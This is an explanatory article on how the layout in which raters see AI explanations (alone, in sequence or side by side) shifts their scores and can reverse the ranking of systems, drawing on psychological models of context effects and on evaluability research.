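# Rating explanations side by side: how presentation shifts scores and can reverse the order of systems

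## Rating explanations alone, in sequence and side by side

In artificial intelligence, an explanation is something a system offers as the reason for its output, such as a sentence, a set of highlighted words or a similar case. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops such explanations, often judge them by asking people to score them, say from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The score depends partly on the explanation, but it can also depend on whether the rater saw it alone or with others, and on how good the others were. This matters most when an evaluator is comparing two systems' explanations, because the system that scores higher when raters see each explanation alone may score lower when they see the two together.

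Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, describe three common forms of explanation for systems that work with text. The system can highlight the input words that counted most, pick out supporting facts from a document, or write a reason in free text. In one of their examples, a system accepts that a man is touching a truck and gives the reason that he is leaning over it, which implies touching it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also covers chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before it answers. Counterfactual explanations show the user what change to the input would have produced a different output.

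Raters score explanations for many qualities. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and sorted the measures into trust, understanding, usability (which includes helpfulness and satisfaction) and the joint performance of human and machine. Measuring performance requires a task with right answers, but the other measures often come from questionnaires. One established questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reprints in full. Raters respond to eight statements, including that the explanations "contain sufficient details" and "appear complete to me", on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Satisfaction here means how well users feel they understand the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) distinguishes it from "goodness", which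 independent judges can assess with a checklist, outside actual use. Neither satisfaction nor goodness measures what Sun calls faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computed.

### One task in three layouts

Suppose a fact-checking system has read two passages and labelled the claim "Vitamin C prevents colds" false. Three versions of the system give these reasons:

- A: "A trial of 600 adults found as many colds with vitamin C as without it."
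- B: "A trial of 600 adults found as many colds with vitamin C as without it. The second passage reports fewer colds, but only among marathon runners, so the verdict is not certain."
- C: "The evidence does not support the claim."

Raters see the claim and the verdict but not the passages, and they score each reason's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

In separate evaluation, the rater sees only A, which looks complete. The rater cannot tell from the screen that a second passage exists or how much a reason of this kind could have included.

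In sequential presentation, the rater sees the reasons one after another. Someone who has just read C will probably find A informative. If B comes last, the rater learns about the marathon runners only after scoring A, and many forms do not let people go back. A rater who sees B first scores A knowing what it leaves out. Two people can therefore score the same sentence with different knowledge just because they saw the reasons in a different order.

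In joint evaluation, raters see all the reasons at once. Every rater has the same information about the set and can go back and forth between the reasons before settling on any score.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, defined joint evaluation as judging two options side by side, and separate evaluation as judging each one alone. Sequential presentation falls between the two, since a rater may remember the first item and compare the second with it.

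Not all studies fit a single layout. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, tested explanations of film recommendations and wanted to avoid comparisons, arguing that asking people to compare explanations suggests that some must be better than others. Three groups of participants each received one type of explanation, and a fourth group received none. But each of the 326 participants who finished evaluated three recommendations, so people in the explanation groups saw three explanations of the same type. They did not see the other types, but this was not strictly separate evaluation, which requires each rater to see only one item.

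*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) is a simpler example of sequential presentation. Its 234 participants saw eight explanations one at a time, in random order, and scored them on 5-point scales. The 167 participants in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also rated explanations in sequence, but the researchers grouped the explanations by dataset to reduce mental effort. As a side effect, the explanations a rater had just read were usually also the easiest to compare with the next one.

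*VisExMEM* (2026), a paper on automatic checking of image captions, is a current example of joint evaluation. Annotators receive an image, its caption and explanations from four hidden systems, labelled A to D in an order that varies. They rate the four one at a time, but their answers lock only when a second task opens after the last rating. An annotator can apparently still lower the score for A after reading D.

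### What the rater sees and what the rater gives

The designer of such a study decides whether raters see one item or several and, separately, whether they give a score or a preference. Psychologists call the first choice the evaluation mode and the second the evaluation scale. People who evaluate AI systems often use the words "absolute" and "relative" without distinguishing the two.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they evaluated generated text, has separate questions for what raters see and how they respond. In the first, an assessment is "absolute" if evaluators see output from one system at a time and "relative" if they see output from several systems together. The later question has options such as direct rating and ranking. A researcher whose raters scored four explanations shown together from 1 to 5 would have to tick "relative"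 for the first question and "direct quality estimation" for the second. Belz and Thomson (2025) kept the absolute-or-relative question in *HEDS 3.0*, the current version of the form. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) uses the same two terms but notes that annotators who see several outputs may either rate them all or rank them.

It is clearer to use "absolute" and "relative" only for the type of response a rater gives. An absolute rating is a score given to one item on a fixed scale, whether or not other items are in view. A relative judgement is a choice between items, or a ranking of them, with no score for any single item. If a rater sees two explanations together and scores each from 1 to 5, those scores are absolute ratings made in joint evaluation.

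That combination is the main concern about presentation. Readers know that a ranking compares explanations, but they can easily take an average of 3.9 out of 5 as a measurement of one explanation by itself, since it looks the same whether the raters saw one explanation or four.

Some studies collect both rankings and ratings. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 participants worked through six scenes set in smart environments such as an automated home. For each scene, they ranked three paper snippets: a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and a "no explanation" option. At the end, they scored the causal and counterfactual types for clarity and usefulness while looking at a list of all the explanations. These scores are absolute ratings, but participants gave them after comparing the two types six times, so people who had seen only one type might score it differently.

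### Names for the shifts

An explanation's companions are the other items a rater sees with it or shortly before it. A context effect occurs when companions change an item's score while the item itself stays the same. Suppose raters who see reason A about vitamin C alone give it an average score of 3.5 (all the numbers here are invented).

- *Contrast* moves a score away from the companions: A drops to 3.0 beside the fuller reason B, or climbs to 4.0 beside the empty reason C.
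- *Assimilation* moves a score towards the companions: A climbs to 3.8 beside B.
- *Anchoring* is the pull of a value or item met earlier on a later score: a rater who has just given B a 5 gives A a 4, where the same rater would otherwise have given a 3.
- *Order reversal* means that one system scores above another under one form of presentation and below it under a different one: alone, A averages 3.5 and B 3.3, but side by side A averages 3.0 and B 4.2.

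The last example is plausible. People who read B alone may find it long and tentative. When they read it next to A, the same sentence about marathon runners shows them that A omits something. A context effect can also change scores without changing the order of the systems. If every explanation scored half a point lower in joint evaluation, the averages would be wrong as measures of each explanation by itself, but the systems would keep the same order.

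### How researchers design their studies

Few papers on explainable AI test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 such papers over a decade, or 0.7% of the literature it searched.

Surveys of the existing studies report their experimental designs. Each participant sees only one condition in a between-subjects design and every condition in a within-subjects design. Mixed designs vary some factors between participants and others within participants. Besides Rong and colleagues, two reviews give counts of these designs. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed studies of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's output. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) covered recommender systems and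 other software that gives advice.

| Survey | Studies counted | Between-subjects | Within-subjects | Mixed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | 97 papers | just above 55% | around 30% | about 15% | none listed |
| Müller | 68 studies | 22.1% | 22.1% | 47.6% | 5.9% unspecified, 2.9% with no experimental variation |
| Nunes and Jannach | 45 studies | 20 (44%) | 21 (47%) | not a category | 4 (9%) with a single condition |

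The shares differ a good deal, and the three reviews cover different literatures. Müller left out studies that collected only ratings or preferences, so those figures are weak evidence about rating practice. Nunes and Jannach searched the databases in August 2016, before most current systems existed. The survey by Rong and colleagues is the most relevant of the three. Close to half of the studies it covers used within-subjects or mixed designs, in which participants experienced more than one condition.

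We can't tell from these surveys what share of published scores comes from joint evaluation, because their counts don't directly show how the explanations were laid out. A within-subjects study can show its explanations in sequence or side by side, although Rong and colleagues describe participants as passing through the conditions sequentially. A between-subjects study can show each person several explanations of one type, as Manderlier and colleagues did. Sometimes the conditions differ in dataset or model while the type of explanation stays the same.

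*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a conference in July 2026, describes a study in which participants ranked explanations shown together. The paper introduces CLUE, a method that explains why a fact-checking model is unsure by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. The study covered 40 claims and 120 explanations, and each of the 12 participants saw ten claims. Each claim came with two evidence documents, the model's verdict, its numerical certainty and three explanations, one from an ordinary prompt and two from variants of CLUE. Participants ranked the three for helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency and overall quality, and could give near-identical explanations the same rank. Neutral labels hid the source of each explanation, and the order was random for each claim.

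Sun and colleagues report that CLUE explanations ranked first 67 to 78% of the time, about twice as often as those from the ordinary prompt. But CLUE supplied two of the three explanations in every set, so a participant who ranked at random, without ties, would put one of them first 67% of the time. The observed figure was 67.8% for overall quality and 76.2% for non-redundancy. The non-redundancy result is more promising because it is more than nine percentage points above chance, and the standard error is roughly four points. That estimate is based on about 120 rankings per criterion, from 12 participants with ten claims each, and the true error is somewhat larger because each person contributed ten rankings.

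The mean ranks for overall quality, where 1 is best, were also close, at 1.97 for the ordinary prompt and 1.91 and 1.93 for the two variants. Participants hardly agreed on overall quality. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was at most 0.16 in all four groups of claims.

The case for CLUE on overall quality is therefore weak in this part of the study, whatever its merits on the automatic tests. The make-up of the set inflates the share of first places, and would do so even if the other explanations in the set had no influence on how people judged each one. The rankings also don't show whether the three explanations of a given claim were all good or all poor.

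### Why explanations may be especially exposed

Explanation quality has no standard unit, as length does, and Nunes and Jannach found no clear consensus on what makes an explanation good. Schuff and colleagues argue that a universal definition is impossible, because quality depends on who receives the explanation and for what purpose. For example, a heat map over a text may help a developer debug the system but confuse a customer who only wants to use it. Schuff and colleagues also hold that quality has several dimensions, which can vary independently. A rater who must give a single score has to decide what counts, and seeing another explanation that happens to be strong on one dimension may well determine that choice.

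*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* distinguishes criteria on which an output can be judged as good as possible from those on which outputs can only be compared. A text with no grammatical errors is fully grammatical, but there is no general way to decide that a text is as fluent as it can be, only which of two texts is more fluent. Much of what people ask about explanations seems to be of the second kind. For example, a rater asked whether an explanation has "sufficient details" has little basis for judging what more detail would look like if they have seen only that explanation.

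Raters could learn a norm from long experience, as a teacher who has marked hundreds of essays knows roughly what a good one contains. Most raters of explanations lack that experience. In Müller's review, at least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople, and 8.8% used experts in the subject of the images. Psychologists would say that the quality of an explanation has low evaluability, meaning that people find it hard to judge without something to compare it to. If that is right, seeing other explanations should change scores for detail and completeness more than scores for grammar, because raters can see a grammatical mistake in any layout.

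## How the other items in a set shift a score

Psychologists had studied context effects in judgments of dot patterns, faces, prices and salaries for decades before anyone rated an AI system's explanations. Their models predict which way a score will move and how far. Applying those models to explanations requires the extra assumption that raters treat quality as a single quantity, much as they treat darkness or pay.

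### Distance from an average

Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, first published in 1947, is the simplest of the models. In this theory, raters judge each new item by its distance from the adaptation level, an average of the relevant things they have seen. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, describe this level as a weighted average of the items in the study, the background and the rater's memories from before the study (the residual context).

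Suppose that each explanation has an underlying value from 0 to 10, and a rater sees four with values 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is 5, so the explanation worth 6 is one point above average. In a set with values 5, 6, 9 and 10, the average is 7.5, and the same explanation is 1.5 points below average. If the rater judges each explanation only against the others in its set, this one should score above the middle of the scale in the first set and below the middle in the second. This shift is called contrast. When explanations are shown one at a time, the average changes as the rater reads, so an ordinary explanation should score well after several poor ones.

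Memory also affects scores. Birnbaum and Rouvere describe a 1963 study in which Rethlingshafer and Hinckley asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten answered 36 on average, college students 41, and people in their seventies 49. Adaptation-level theory can fit these answers if the rater's own age counts toward the average it uses as the neutral point.

Showing each rater a single item doesn't remove the effect of context. The rater still compares the item with something, and the researcher doesn't know what. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, object on similar grounds to the advice that each person should make only one judgement. Raters may then judge each item against a different standard, and the researcher can't tell from such a study whether they did.

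In Helson's theory, the other items affect a score only through the set's average. The sets {2, 4, 6, 8} and {4, 4.5, 5.5, 6} both average 5, so the theory predicts the same score in both for an explanation worth 6, even though it is second best in the first set and best in the second.

### Range and rank

Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in 1965 as an alternative. In this theory raters compromise between two habits. They divide the distance from the worst item to the best into equal steps, and they try to use each point on the scale equally often. The first habit gives an item a range value R, and the second gives it a frequency value F. The judgement J is a weighted average of the two:

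- R = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)
- F = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1), where the worst item has rank 1
- J = wR + (1 − w)F

All three run from 0 to 1, and w, also between 0 and 1, is the weight of the range. Studies typically find a weight of about 0.5, according to Birnbaum and Rouvere, who attach w to F instead of R (at 0.5 this makes no difference). On a scale from 1 to 5, the predicted score is 1 + 4J. With w = 0.5, the two sets from the earlier example come out like this:

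| Set | Value | R | F | J | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 4, 6, 8} | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| | **6** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | **3.67** |
| | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| {5, 6, 9, 10} | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| | **6** | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 | **2.07** |
| | 9 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 3.93 |
| | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |

The score for the explanation with an underlying value of 6 drops by 1.6 points on a five-point scale, although the explanation itself has not changed. Both sets have an average score of 3.0, even though the explanations in the second set are better by 2.5 points of underlying value.

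This happens because F averages 0.5 in any set without ties, so the mean score depends only on where the items lie within the set's range. Parducci infers in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment* that the overall mean follows the skew of the set. If the second set were {2, 8, 9, 10}, its average value would fall from 7.5 to 7.25, but its mean score would rise to 3.31, because one very poor explanation makes the other three look good.

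In this simple form, the theory always gives the worst item a 1 and the best a 5. This is absurd when there are only two items, because two nearly equal explanations would get scores at opposite ends of the scale. The prediction is less extreme if the set also includes items the rater remembers, known as residual context. For example, if a rater sees explanations worth 5 and 6 and remembers others worth 1 and 10, treating all four as the set gives the two being rated scores of 2.56 and 3.44. The tendency to spread scores over the whole scale, which listening-test researchers call range-equalising bias, should therefore be strongest in people with few such memories, which probably includes most raters of explanations.

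### Why the order holds within a set

Take two explanations from the same set, one better than the other. On the 1 to 5 scale, the theory puts this gap between their scores:

4 × [w × (difference in value / range of the set) + (1 − w) × (difference in rank / (number of items − 1))]

Neither term can be negative, and at least one is positive for every value of w. The better explanation therefore always scores higher, whatever other items are in the set.

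The other items in a set change the size of the gap between two scores. Explanations worth 4 and 6 score 1.33 points apart in the set {2, 4, 6, 8}. In {4, 5, 5.5, 6} they score four points apart, because the range is narrow and other items lie between them. In {0, 1, 4, 6, 9, 10} the gap is only 0.8 points. A researcher who uses the gap to measure how much better one system is could get almost any answer by changing the rest of the set.

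The guarantee covers only scores from the same set. In the table, an explanation worth 8 gets 5.00 in the first set, while one worth 9 gets 3.93 in the second. Mellers and Birnbaum found this kind of reversal in an experiment where students estimated the darkness of dot patterns relative to a standard. A group that saw mostly light patterns gave a 27-dot pattern a higher average estimate than a group that saw mostly dark patterns gave a 40-dot pattern. Within every group, the 40-dot pattern had the higher average.

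### Experiments with dots and salaries

Those estimates come from an experiment in which 883 undergraduates judged how dark dot patterns were. Each student saw 11 patterns together on one sheet, so this was joint evaluation. The 520 students who used ordinary rating scales gave absolute ratings. Six patterns, with between 12 and 90 dots, were the same for everyone. The other five were light for some students (14 to 23 dots) and dark for the rest (47 to 77 dots).

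When most patterns in the set were light, students rated the 12-dot and 18-dot patterns further apart than the 60-dot and 90-dot patterns, and when most were dark, they did the reverse. Range-frequency theory predicts this because items in a crowded part of the range differ more in rank. The effect was still large on a scale from 1 to 100, so a finer scale does not remove it.

Birnbaum and Rouvere tested range-frequency theory against five rivals, including Helson's adaptation-level theory, using material closer to everyday evaluation. In their first experiment, 325 people read a list of 22 salaries for the same job and rated from 1 to 7 how happy they would be with each. A salary of $46,000 ranked ninth from the bottom in one list and fourteenth in the other. Participants rated it higher in the second list, in line with its rank. Adaptation-level theory predicts a slightly lower rating in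 that list, because its mean was slightly higher.

The second experiment kept the ranks of 13 salaries fixed but changed the lowest salary in the list ($26,000 or $40,000) and the highest ($52,000 or $70,000). The 13 salaries were rated highest in the list from $26,000 to $52,000 and lowest in the list from $40,000 to $70,000. Their ratings rose most steeply with salary in the narrowest list, from $40,000 to $52,000. If ratings depended only on rank, they would have been the same in every list. Of the six theories, only range-frequency theory fitted both experiments.

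The fit depends, though, on leaving out 104 participants in the first experiment whose answers followed unusual patterns, and whom Birnbaum and Rouvere analysed separately. Of these, 64 came from one list and 40 from the other. Most gave every salary the same rating. Some wrote that nobody could live on such pay, while others found all the salaries unbelievably high. Residual context can explain such answers, but the theory's success in this experiment is limited to the two-thirds of participants who used the scale as expected. Even their average ratings stayed away from the ends of the scale, falling between 1.6 and 5.6.

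Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied the theory to a task closer to judging quality, in which people rated hypothetical students' performance based on exam scores. Birnbaum and Rouvere count that study among those whose results agree with the work on simple physical materials.

### When companions pull a score towards them

Better items in a set can sometimes raise a score, although in both theories they lower it. Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman (1987), in *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness*, observed both effects with photographs of faces. When participants saw the faces one at a time, they rated the same face higher in a series of mostly less attractive faces (contrast). When they saw the faces in pairs, they rated a face lower beside a less attractive one (assimilation), while contrast with earlier pairs continued in the same session. In the account that best explained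 the results, raters first judge each face against the whole series, and then the two judgements in a pair influence each other.

In *Context effects on the perceived physical attractiveness of faces*, participants saw an average face between two others, and their ratings of it moved towards its neighbours. This assimilation was still present several minutes after the neighbours had gone. *Beauty Beyond Compare* (2013) reports contrast when faces appeared in sequence. Moderately unattractive faces looked worse after moderately attractive ones, and moderately attractive faces looked better after moderately unattractive ones.

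Layout alone does not determine whether a companion item produces contrast or assimilation. The students with the dot patterns saw all 11 at once and still showed contrast. What the rater does with the companion seems to matter more. *Constructing reality and its alternatives* (Schwarz and Bless, 1991) proposes that people who include a companion in their mental picture of the item move their judgement towards it. If they exclude it, they can use it as a standard, and the judgement moves away.

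The rater's goal may determine whether assimilation or contrast occurs. In *Assimilation and Contrast in Price Evaluations*, Cunha and Shulman (2011) link contrast in price judgements to the goal of telling products apart. When people have this goal, a cut in the lowest price makes the other products seem more expensive. People whose goal is to generalise across the category judge prices differently.

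Raters who see rival systems' explanations side by side have strong reason to distinguish between them, so contrast is probably more likely than assimilation. Assimilation seems more likely when raters believe that all the explanations come from one system, because they may be forming an impression of that system as they rate.

Contrast may also be short-lived. Brewer (2003) found it only when people rated the anchor and the target on the same dimension, and only for the first of several targets. If that holds for explanations, a superb example in the instructions would lower the first score a rater gives but not the later ones. It would also have little effect on clarity scores if raters had judged the example only for completeness. Adaptation-level theory predicts a longer effect, since the example stays in the average.

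### How anchors work

In most research on anchoring, the anchor is a number and people estimate a quantity, such as the weight of an animal. Birnbaum and Rouvere regard the usual account, anchoring and adjustment, as Helson's adaptation-level theory without the residual context, since both average an anchor with other values. In Helson's theory, people compare items with this average, so a high anchor makes the items look lower, whereas in anchoring research the average is the person's answer, so a high anchor raises the answer.

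Psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes two leading theories. In the theory of effortful adjustment, people start at the anchor and move away from it step by step until they reach a value that seems plausible, so they end up on the anchor's side of the plausible range. In the theory of scale distortion, the anchor changes how large other numbers feel. Someone might think 1,000 pounds is a reasonable weight for a giraffe, but after considering a much smaller weight, they feel that 1,000 pounds is a lot and name a lower figure.

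A third theory is about memory. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler argued that comparing a target with an anchor brings certain information to mind, which then influences the absolute judgement. For instance, a rater who has just asked whether explanation A is as detailed as B may have noticed mainly the details A contains. The theory also allows for contrast, which Strack and Mussweiler found when the information that came to mind was unrepresentative of the target and the two things people judged were different enough.

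None of these theories covers all the evidence. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no sign that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. In *Anchors aweigh*, Oppenheimer, LeBoeuf and Brewer (2008) had participants draw lines, and those who drew long ones later gave higher numerical estimates of length. The drawing involved no numbers, so the anchor can't have worked by changing how people used a particular numerical scale. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggest that the anchor primes a general sense of size.

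In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, people answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale after considering the anchor and before giving their estimate. If anchors worked by distorting the scale, those values should have distorted it again. The original anchors still influenced the estimates, and the last value people considered had little effect. But people were estimating physical quantities in units with fixed meanings, such as pounds. A rating like "very helpful" has no fixed meaning, so scale distortion could still matter a good deal for ratings of explanations.

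### A changed impression or a changed use of the scale

Scale distortion is one side of an older dispute about context effects in general. A rater first forms an impression of the item and then turns that impression into a number. When an explanation's score drops from 3.67 to 2.07, either step could be responsible. The explanation may seem worse to the rater beside good ones, or it may seem the same while the rater now reserves the high numbers for the others.

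If the other items change only how people use the scale, people who choose between two explanations should prefer the same one whatever else they have seen, and a researcher could in principle correct the scores. If the other items change people's impression of an explanation, choices and rankings can shift too.

Ratings of single items always involve both steps, so they can't show which one the companions changed. Mellers and Birnbaum asked 80 new students to judge the difference in darkness between two patterns from the same sheets. If the companions had changed the impressions, students with mostly light patterns should have seen a bigger difference between 12 and 18 dots than between 60 and 90, and students with mostly dark patterns the opposite. The single ratings had followed this pattern, but the judged differences came out in nearly the same order in both groups. This suggests that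 the companions had changed how students used the scale, not their impressions.

In their next experiment, 157 students compared the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle, and this time the other items in the set did change the values implied by the students' answers. A pattern of 27 dots counted as darker when most of the other patterns were light. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that people who compare unlike things first judge each one against others of its kind, much as someone deciding whether a salary is fair for a job compares the salary with other salaries and the job with other jobs.

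That conclusion casts doubt on an experiment that seemed to support the view that the other items change raters' impressions. In *Specificity in contrast effects*, one group judged a series of word definitions with strong signs of schizophrenia, and another judged a series with weak signs. Both groups then saw pairs of one definition and one handwriting sample, and chose which was more indicative of schizophrenia. Those who had seen the strong signs typically chose the handwriting. Because a choice uses no rating scale, the researchers took this as evidence that the definitions themselves seemed milder. But definitions and handwriting are different kinds of things, so the raters may have judged each definition relative to the others they had seen, as the students did with dots and circles.

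Context effects on judgements of attractiveness are harder to dismiss, because people are comparing faces with other faces. *Attractiveness difference magnitude affected by context, range, and categorization* reports that context could widen the differences people saw among attractive faces and narrow those among unattractive ones. When participants thought of the faces as two separate groups, the widening disappeared but the narrowing remained. Both effects disappeared when the gap between the attractive and unattractive faces was much larger.

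Researchers have also tested whether the other items in a set change people's impressions by using tasks that don't ask them to rate the quality itself. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, participants judged how similar colours were without naming them. Their judgements changed when 90% of the colours, rather than half, came from one category. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* tested memory, and the values that people recalled depended on how densely the other values were packed.

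For items shown in sequence, Jones, Love and Maddox separate the previous item's effect on perception from its effect on decisions. In their task, people learn to sort items into categories and get feedback on each answer. Because any item can belong to any category, the researchers can isolate the effect on decisions by holding the previous item constant and varying its category. They can isolate the effect on perception by holding the category constant and varying the item. This method is hard to copy with explanations because no feedback gives the correct score. Raters who gave the same previous explanation different scores may simply differ in how strict they are.

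The evidence that the other items in a set leave raters' impressions unchanged is strongest for material that varies in one simple way, such as the dot patterns. Explanations vary in quality along several dimensions, which makes them more like faces or pairs of unlike things. It would therefore be risky to assume that the other explanations in a set affect only the scores and not the raters' impressions.

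Explanations can also change what the rater knows. A rater who reads the longer reason about vitamin C can see what the shorter one leaves out, whereas a dark dot pattern contains no facts about a light one. This effect should appear in choices and rankings as well as in ratings. None of these models describes it, because in all of them the other items can at most make an item's underlying value look larger or smaller.

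## When a shift in scores reverses the order of two systems

A context effect that shifts, stretches or squeezes the scale equally for every system leaves their order unchanged. Presentation can reverse the order of two systems only if it affects them differently. This can happen because raters respond to different qualities when they see explanations together, because one system's explanations are shown alongside better ones than the other's are, or because the scores come from studies that don't share a scale.

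### Different weights alone and together

Suppose that raters judge explanations on fluency and completeness, each from 1 to 5, and that the overall score is a weighted average of the two. Explanation A is fluent but leaves a lot out, with 5 for fluency and 2 for completeness. Explanation B is clumsier and fuller, with 3 and 5. With these invented numbers, a change in the weights is enough to reverse the order:

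| | Weight of fluency | Weight of completeness | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | 0.8 | 0.2 | **4.4** | 3.4 |
| Seen together | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | **4.2** |

If w is the weight of fluency, A scores 2 + 3w and B scores 5 − 2w, so A leads by 5w − 3. The order changes when w passes 0.6. A drop from 0.8 to 0.65 would cut A's lead from 1.0 to 0.25 but leave the order the same. This kind of reversal can happen only when each system is better on one quality, because if A were better on both, no positive weights could put B ahead. Such trade-offs are probably common among explanations, since extra detail often makes a text harder to read.

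Hsee's evaluability hypothesis gives a reason for the weights to change. People find an attribute hard to evaluate when they don't know its usual range or average, so it has little influence when they judge one option alone. When two options are side by side, people can see which is better on that attribute, and its influence grows. The hypothesis therefore also predicts the direction of any reversal, because the option that is better on the hard attribute gains from joint evaluation. If fluency is easier to judge in isolation than completeness, A should lead when the systems are rated separately and B should lead when they are rated side by side.

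People can understand an attribute and still find it hard to evaluate. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the example of a traveller who knows what $50 is worth but not whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. A rater can likewise count two reasons in an explanation without knowing whether that is few.

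In one of Hsee's experiments, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates were willing to pay the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 for the experienced one and $32,700 for the one with better grades. They knew what a good grade average was at their own university, but had little idea how many KY programs was a lot. Most of the change came from the experienced candidate, whose offer was $6,400 higher when students saw both.

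Another experiment tested the explanation more directly by making the hard attribute easier to judge. The 202 participants priced one or both of two CD players, one with better sound and the other with room for more discs. Sound quality was given as "total harmonic distortion", which meant little to most of them. They offered more for the better-sounding player when they saw both ($228 against $204) and less when they saw only one ($212 against $256). Other participants were also told the best and worst distortion figures on the market, and they offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw both ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177). If the same is true of explanations, showing raters examples of a very complete and a very incomplete explanation should make reversals less likely.

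Presentation may change how well raters can judge an attribute, rather than how much weight they give it. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a college applicant's potential from 0 to 10 on the basis of one exam score. Students who had no information about the exam gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average of 5.13 and one with 1,400 points 5.84. Among students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30. The first group may have cared about the exam just as much, but they couldn't tell a good score from a bad one.

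The same thing could happen with A and B. Suppose raters weight fluency at 0.4 and completeness at 0.6 in both layouts, but without a comparison they assume both explanations are middling in completeness, at 3.5. Rated alone, A scores 4.1 and B scores 3.3. Rated together, A scores 3.2 and B scores 4.2, as before, so the order reverses even though the weights are the same.

A researcher could distinguish these two possibilities by collecting separate scores for completeness. If raters can't judge the completeness of an explanation seen alone, A and B will get similar completeness scores in separate evaluation and very different ones in joint evaluation. If the weights change instead, the completeness scores will stay the same, but the overall scores will follow them more closely in joint evaluation. In both cases, reversals should occur mainly in pairs where each explanation is better than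 the other in some way.

### When the worse option wins alone

The candidates and CD players each had advantages, but *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) found reversals even when one option was plainly worth more. In one experiment, 104 students imagined shopping for dinnerware at a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers, but two of the cups and seven of the saucers were broken, which left seven more usable pieces than in the smaller set. Students who saw only the smaller set offered more than students who saw only the bigger one, but students who saw both offered more for the bigger.

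Two other experiments used ice cream. In the first, one seller put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, while another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, which overflowed. The second experiment replaced the stated amounts with life-size drawings, and the larger serving exactly filled its cup. These are the average prices that students were willing to pay:

| Experiment | Students | Larger option, alone | Smaller option, alone | Larger option, together | Smaller option, together |
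|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, amounts stated | 69 | $1.66 | **$2.26** | **$1.85** | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, drawings only | 98 | $1.80 | **$2.23** | **$2.02** | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | 104 | $23.25 | **$32.69** | **$32.03** | $29.70 |

Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but everyone can see whether a cup is full. Fullness doesn't change the amount of ice cream, but people treat it as a second attribute, so an option can be better in every way that matters and still be valued less in separate evaluation. Hsee expected the effect to be weaker among people in the ice cream business, who know how to judge a serving in ounces, and to disappear if both cups overflowed.

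The two reasons about vitamin C are much like the two sets of dinnerware. The fuller reason contains every word of the shorter one, but its admission of doubt may lower its score when someone reads it alone, as the broken saucers lowered the value people put on the larger set.

The evidence for the full reversal is weaker than it appeared from the original figures, because a replication found the reversal for ice cream but not for dinnerware. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the dinnerware experiment and the first ice cream experiment with 403 participants. In separate evaluation, people again valued the smaller option more, by 0.76 standard deviations for the dinnerware and 0.32 for the ice cream. In joint evaluation, they preferred the larger serving of ice cream, but the effect for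 the dinnerware was only 0.09 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.23).

In a 2025 conference talk about this replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, the speaker suggested that the supposed mechanism may be wrong. The worry is reasonable, because if people can see that the bigger set includes all of the smaller one and still won't pay more for it, difficulty in judging amounts can't be the only reason its price stays low. Perhaps broken crockery puts people off even when they can judge the amounts easily. But the replication did not cover the CD players, where Hsee changed evaluability itself and the reversal disappeared as predicted. If explanations behave like the dinnerware, seeing the alternative may not fully correct a low score for a fuller but less tidy explanation.

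### How the rest of a set changes a trade-off

In range-frequency theory, the better of two items in a set always scores higher, whatever else the set contains, but only if quality is a single quantity. When items vary on two qualities, the other items in the set can reverse the order of the two items, even when the same raters see both.

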